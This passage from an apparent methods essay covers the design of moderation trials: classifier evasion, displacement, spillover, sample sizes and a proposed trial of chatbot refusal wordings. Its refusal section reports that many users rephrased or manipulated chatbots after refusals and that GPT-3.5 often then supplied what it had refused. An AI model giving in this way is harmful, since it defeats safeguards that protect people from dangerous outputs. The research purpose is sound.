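Suppose two equal groups, one of which receives corrective messages, each write 1,000 insults in the month after a trial begins. The classifier catches 80% of ordinary insults but only 20% of disguised ones, such as "m0ron". The control group disguises nothing, so the classifier counts 800 insults. The message group has learned to disguise 150 of its insults, so the classifier counts 680 ordinary ones and 30 disguised ones, or 710 in total. The platform would report that the messages reduced abuse by 11%, although both groups wrote the same number of insults.

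This risk affects any trial that uses one classifier both to select participants and to score their later comments. In the trial of private chatbot conversations on Reddit, Foote and colleagues used Perspective to choose whom to invite, with a threshold of 0.7 for comments removed by people and 0.85 for comments removed by software. They used it again to score what participants wrote afterwards. They also counted removals in the communities, a useful check because moderators can recognise a disguised insult.

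Grüning and Katsaros likewise used two measures in their second trial, Perspective scores and reports from other Nextdoor members, and neither changed. Reports are harder to evade than a classifier, but they depend on who sees the posts, and members who see fewer offensive posts will also report fewer.

The best remedy is to have people rate a sample of posts from both groups without knowing which group wrote them. The sample must include posts that the classifier did not flag, because any insults disguised well enough to evade it will be there. Most unflagged posts are harmless, so a purely random sample would be inefficient. If 1% contain a hidden insult, raters would find only about ten in 1,000 posts. Researchers can take more posts from just below the classifier's threshold and give each one less weight in the final estimate.

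Privacy rules can limit how researchers measure later conduct. In the Facebook deletion study, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed data without names and did not look at any individual user's data. This protected people who did not know their comments were part of a study, but it also prevented the researchers from reading later comments to look for disguised threats.

### Users who move elsewhere

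Displacement happens when users take the same behaviour to a place the researchers cannot see, such as another account, community or company. It makes a message look more effective than it is.

The Roblox trials counted all the accounts that the company's software linked to one person as a single user. Otherwise, a suspended player who kept bullying people from another account would have appeared to stop. But if longer suspensions led more people to open accounts that the software could not link, the trials overstated the benefit of longer suspensions.

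Researchers usually have to ask people what they do on other companies' sites. Kalra surveyed more than 8,000 people from the experiment. Among those who had seen the most toxic content beforehand, users with random feeds viewed 23% fewer posts on the platform and reported spending more time on other apps. The survey cannot show what they posted there, and people may not remember their screen time accurately. Still, it suggests that a platform can lose its most difficult users without reducing abuse overall.

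### Spillover between users

In an argument, a message sent to one person will often change how others behave, but the definition of the effect assumes that it doesn't. If a man arguing about a cycle lane receives a prompt and deletes his insult, his opponent has less reason to send one back. If she is in the control group, that group's behaviour also improves, and the trial underestimates the effect.

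Suppose that 30% of users would reoffend without any messages. Getting a message lowers a person's chance of reoffending by 2 points, and having an opponent who gets one lowers it by 1 point. In a trial that sends messages to half of all users, the messages sent to opponents lower everyone's chance by half a point on average. The control group's rate is 29.5% and the message group's is 27.5%, so the measured effect is 2 points. Sending the message to everyone would reduce reoffending to 27%, an effect of 3 points.

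One solution is to randomise whole threads or communities, so that everyone in an argument gets the same treatment. This requires more users, because people in the same thread tend to behave alike and each additional person supplies less new information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of users per thread and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 20 users per thread and a *ρ* of 0.05, the trial needs almost twice as many people.

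Researchers can also check afterwards for spillover between users. Gleason and colleagues wanted to know whether a one-day suspension would deter players less if their friends had been suspended for only an hour. Using half of the players suspended for a day, they tested whether those with more such friends were more likely to reoffend, and found no strong evidence of this (p = 0.152). The test covered only friends, so it provides little evidence about strangers who insult each other during a game.

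### Effects that fade or cancel out

A message may work partly because it is new. Twitter's prompt, for example, became less effective with repetition, so a two-week trial would probably overstate a prompt's effect over a year. Grüning and Katsaros followed 40,000 of the members in their second trial for 200 days and found no change, as in the first 60 days. Researchers running a long trial also need to report results for each period separately, not just a running total.

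Researchers could add a third group whose messages stop after a month, to test whether users have learned something or only respond while the messages continue. If those users keep behaving better than the control group, the messages have had a lasting effect. If they return to their old habits, the platform will have to keep sending messages to maintain the improvement.

Opposite reactions are harder to detect because they can cancel out in the average. If a message makes 80% of users 5 percentage points less likely to reoffend and the other 20% of users 20 points more likely, the average effect is zero. In Kalra's experiment, the random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people saw in the first month by an average of five. The number fell by about 19 among the fifth of users who had previously seen the most toxic posts and rose by about three among the fifth who had seen the fewest.

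Researchers can look for differences in how a message affects users by comparing groups defined by something that happened before the message, such as the number of earlier violations. Grouping people by how they reacted is much less reliable, because users who reply angrily to a warning probably already differed from those who apologise.

Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Researchers should therefore name a few subgroups in advance. With 20 subgroups, about one would appear to react differently by chance alone.

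### How many users a trial needs

Suppose that 30% of flagged users reoffend and a message reduces this by 6% of its value, to 28.2%. That is about the relative improvement that Twitter's prompt achieved in offensive replies. The number of users needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.30 and *p*₂ is 0.282. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The answer is about 10,000 users per group. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 40,000.

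The next table applies the same formula to published trials. The last column shows the smallest fall from 30% that each trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting if it had split its users into two equal groups. With more groups, the smallest detectable fall would be larger.

| Trial | Users | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to men who used a racist slur on Twitter | 242 | 15 points |
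| Private chatbot conversations on Reddit | 893 | 8 points |
| Suspension warnings on Twitter | 4,327 | 4 points |
| Post Guidance on Reddit | 97,616 | 0.8 points |
| Each Nextdoor trial | 100,000 | 0.8 points |
| Twitter's prompt | 219,052 | 0.5 points |
| First Roblox suspension experiment | 511,304 | 0.4 points |

Only the last four trials could reliably detect a fall of 1.8 points. The three smaller trials could easily miss an effect that would matter to a platform with millions of users, so their null results are weak evidence that a message does nothing. Statistically significant results from small trials also tend to exaggerate the true effect, because only a large difference can reach significance.

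Trials need far larger samples when violations are rare. If only 1% of users would break a rule during the trial, detecting a 6% relative fall takes about 420,000 people per group. Enrolling only people who have just been flagged is usually more efficient, because they break rules much more often.

Counting every violation can also require a much larger sample than counting the people who reoffend. In the one-hour group of the first Roblox experiment, users received an average of 0.67 further penalties, with a standard deviation of 7.29 because a few people received a great many. With that much variation, detecting a 6% fall in the average would take more than 500,000 users per group, compared with about 12,000 for a 6% fall in the share of people who reoffended.

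Gleason and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for each user's penalties in the week before the experiment. A user with ten penalties that week will probably get several more whichever group they are in, so subtracting the predictable part leaves less noise. The adjustment removed about 83% of the variation in penalties, which is roughly equivalent to having six times as many users.

### What chat logs show after a refusal

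Randomising refusals is difficult because the company would have to answer some dangerous requests that its chatbot would normally refuse. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by using existing conversations. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer comes close to an experiment.

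Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, looking only at requests with some sign of risk. Four models appeared twice with different users, which made 19 cases, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

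Simply comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer would have been badly wrong for some models, because people who make risky requests tend to stop sooner whatever the chatbot replies. Users refused by Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who got an answer. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the gap shrank to 3 points and could have been due to chance.

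Users who continue a conversation after a refusal have not necessarily accepted it. Of the non-empty messages that followed refusals, 58% repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% used manipulation or other tactics to get round the refusal, compared with 6.5% of messages that followed answers. For GPT-3.5, refused users seemed more likely to continue, though the estimate was very uncertain. Many of those who continued were trying again, and the model often then gave them what it had refused.

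So a company that treats continued use as a sign of goodwill would often be counting people who were still after the same thing.

Wording may matter too. In the logs, short refusals from one version of GPT-4 Turbo reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones reduced it by 9.6. But the model determined the length, perhaps because of something in the request, and a long refusal could include a reason, a rebuke or an alternative. Kireyev says the method cannot separate the effect of refusing from the effect of how the refusal is delivered. The models are also old now, and the users in these logs were often enthusiasts testing what a chatbot would do.

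### A trial for an AI assistant

A company could test the wording of refusals without weakening any safeguard. The trial would enrol users the first time the assistant refused them something, then randomly assign each person to one of four kinds of refusal:

- refusal alone
- refusal with a reason
- refusal with a rebuke
- refusal with an alternative

The same information would be withheld from every group. The last three replies should be about equally long, so that differences in length do not explain the results. Before the trial, a separate panel should read examples to check that people recognise the rebuke and do not mistake the reason for a rebuke.

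The company should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one style of refusal for the whole trial. Otherwise, resentment from a rebuke on Monday could affect how a user behaves after a plain refusal on Tuesday.

If 30% of users who get the plain refusal would make another rule-breaking request within 28 days, detecting a fall to 28.2% with any of the other three styles takes about 13,300 users per group. That is about 53,000 users across the four groups. A single comparison would need about 10,000 per group, but making three raises the chance of a false positive, so each must meet a stricter standard.

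The main outcome would be the share of everyone assigned who made another rule-breaking request by day 28, as judged by raters who did not know which refusal the user had received. Results at three points would help explain it:

| Measured at | What to count |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Repeated requests, divided into honest clarifications and attempts to get round the refusal, and whether the user obtained the withheld information |
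| Day 7 | New rule-breaking requests on days 2 to 7, and days of use |
| Day 28 | New rule-breaking requests on days 8 to 28, departures, and use of other assistants |

On the first day, many users will still want what they asked for, so first-day results mostly show whether the wording makes people more persistent. Results from later periods show whether it affects new requests. Each count should include everyone assigned to a group, even people who broke a rule in an earlier period, because leaving them out would make the groups differ in more than the wording.

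Raters should also judge whether the original request deserved a refusal. They can do this fairly because the user wrote the request before seeing any of the four replies. The trial could then show whether a rebuke deters people like the man who wanted to frighten the account's owner. It could also show how many people like the threatened woman a rebuke drives away. Comparing the effects on these two groups would need a larger sample.

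Roblox excluded users under 13 and the most serious offences from its experiments. A trial of rebukes from an assistant should exclude children and any conversation about suicide, self-harm or abuse, where a rebuke could do serious harm. An independent group should monitor complaints and stop the rebukes early if they seem to be hurting people.

This design cannot measure the effect of refusing compared with answering. The company could test that safely only with requests it would be willing to answer, such as harmless questions that the assistant sometimes refuses by mistake. Those results would be weak evidence about dangerous requests.

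Consent is a harder problem. Users of the Indian platform had agreed to experiments by accepting its terms of service but did not know they were in one, which kept the sample representative and their behaviour natural. Foote and colleagues asked for explicit consent, and only 12% of the people they invited gave it. Those who did may have been unusually willing to talk. A reasonable compromise would be to tell all users that the company tests different wordings, let them opt out and have an ethics board approve the plan.

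Experimenting on people without telling them can go badly wrong. *Outer Limits* (2026) cites the moderators of ChangeMyView, who reported that researchers had posted undisclosed AI-written comments in their community without consulting it. Partly in response, the paper describes a system that changes what participants see on Reddit without publishing the researchers' content to the site.

Outside researchers could use a similar tool to run a version of the trial with volunteers, adding a sentence to the refusals on the volunteers' screens. If the tool worked with several assistants, researchers could also see whether people take a refused request to a competitor, which no single company can see. But volunteers who know that researchers can read their chats may ask for fewer forbidden things, so the company's own trial would still better reflect ordinary behaviour.

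Private chats also contain far more sensitive material than most public comments. The raters should see only short extracts, with names and other identifying details removed, and the company should delete the extracts when the trial ends. It should not fill gaps in its data by recovering chats that users have deleted. The researchers would have to count those users as missing and calculate bounds for them.
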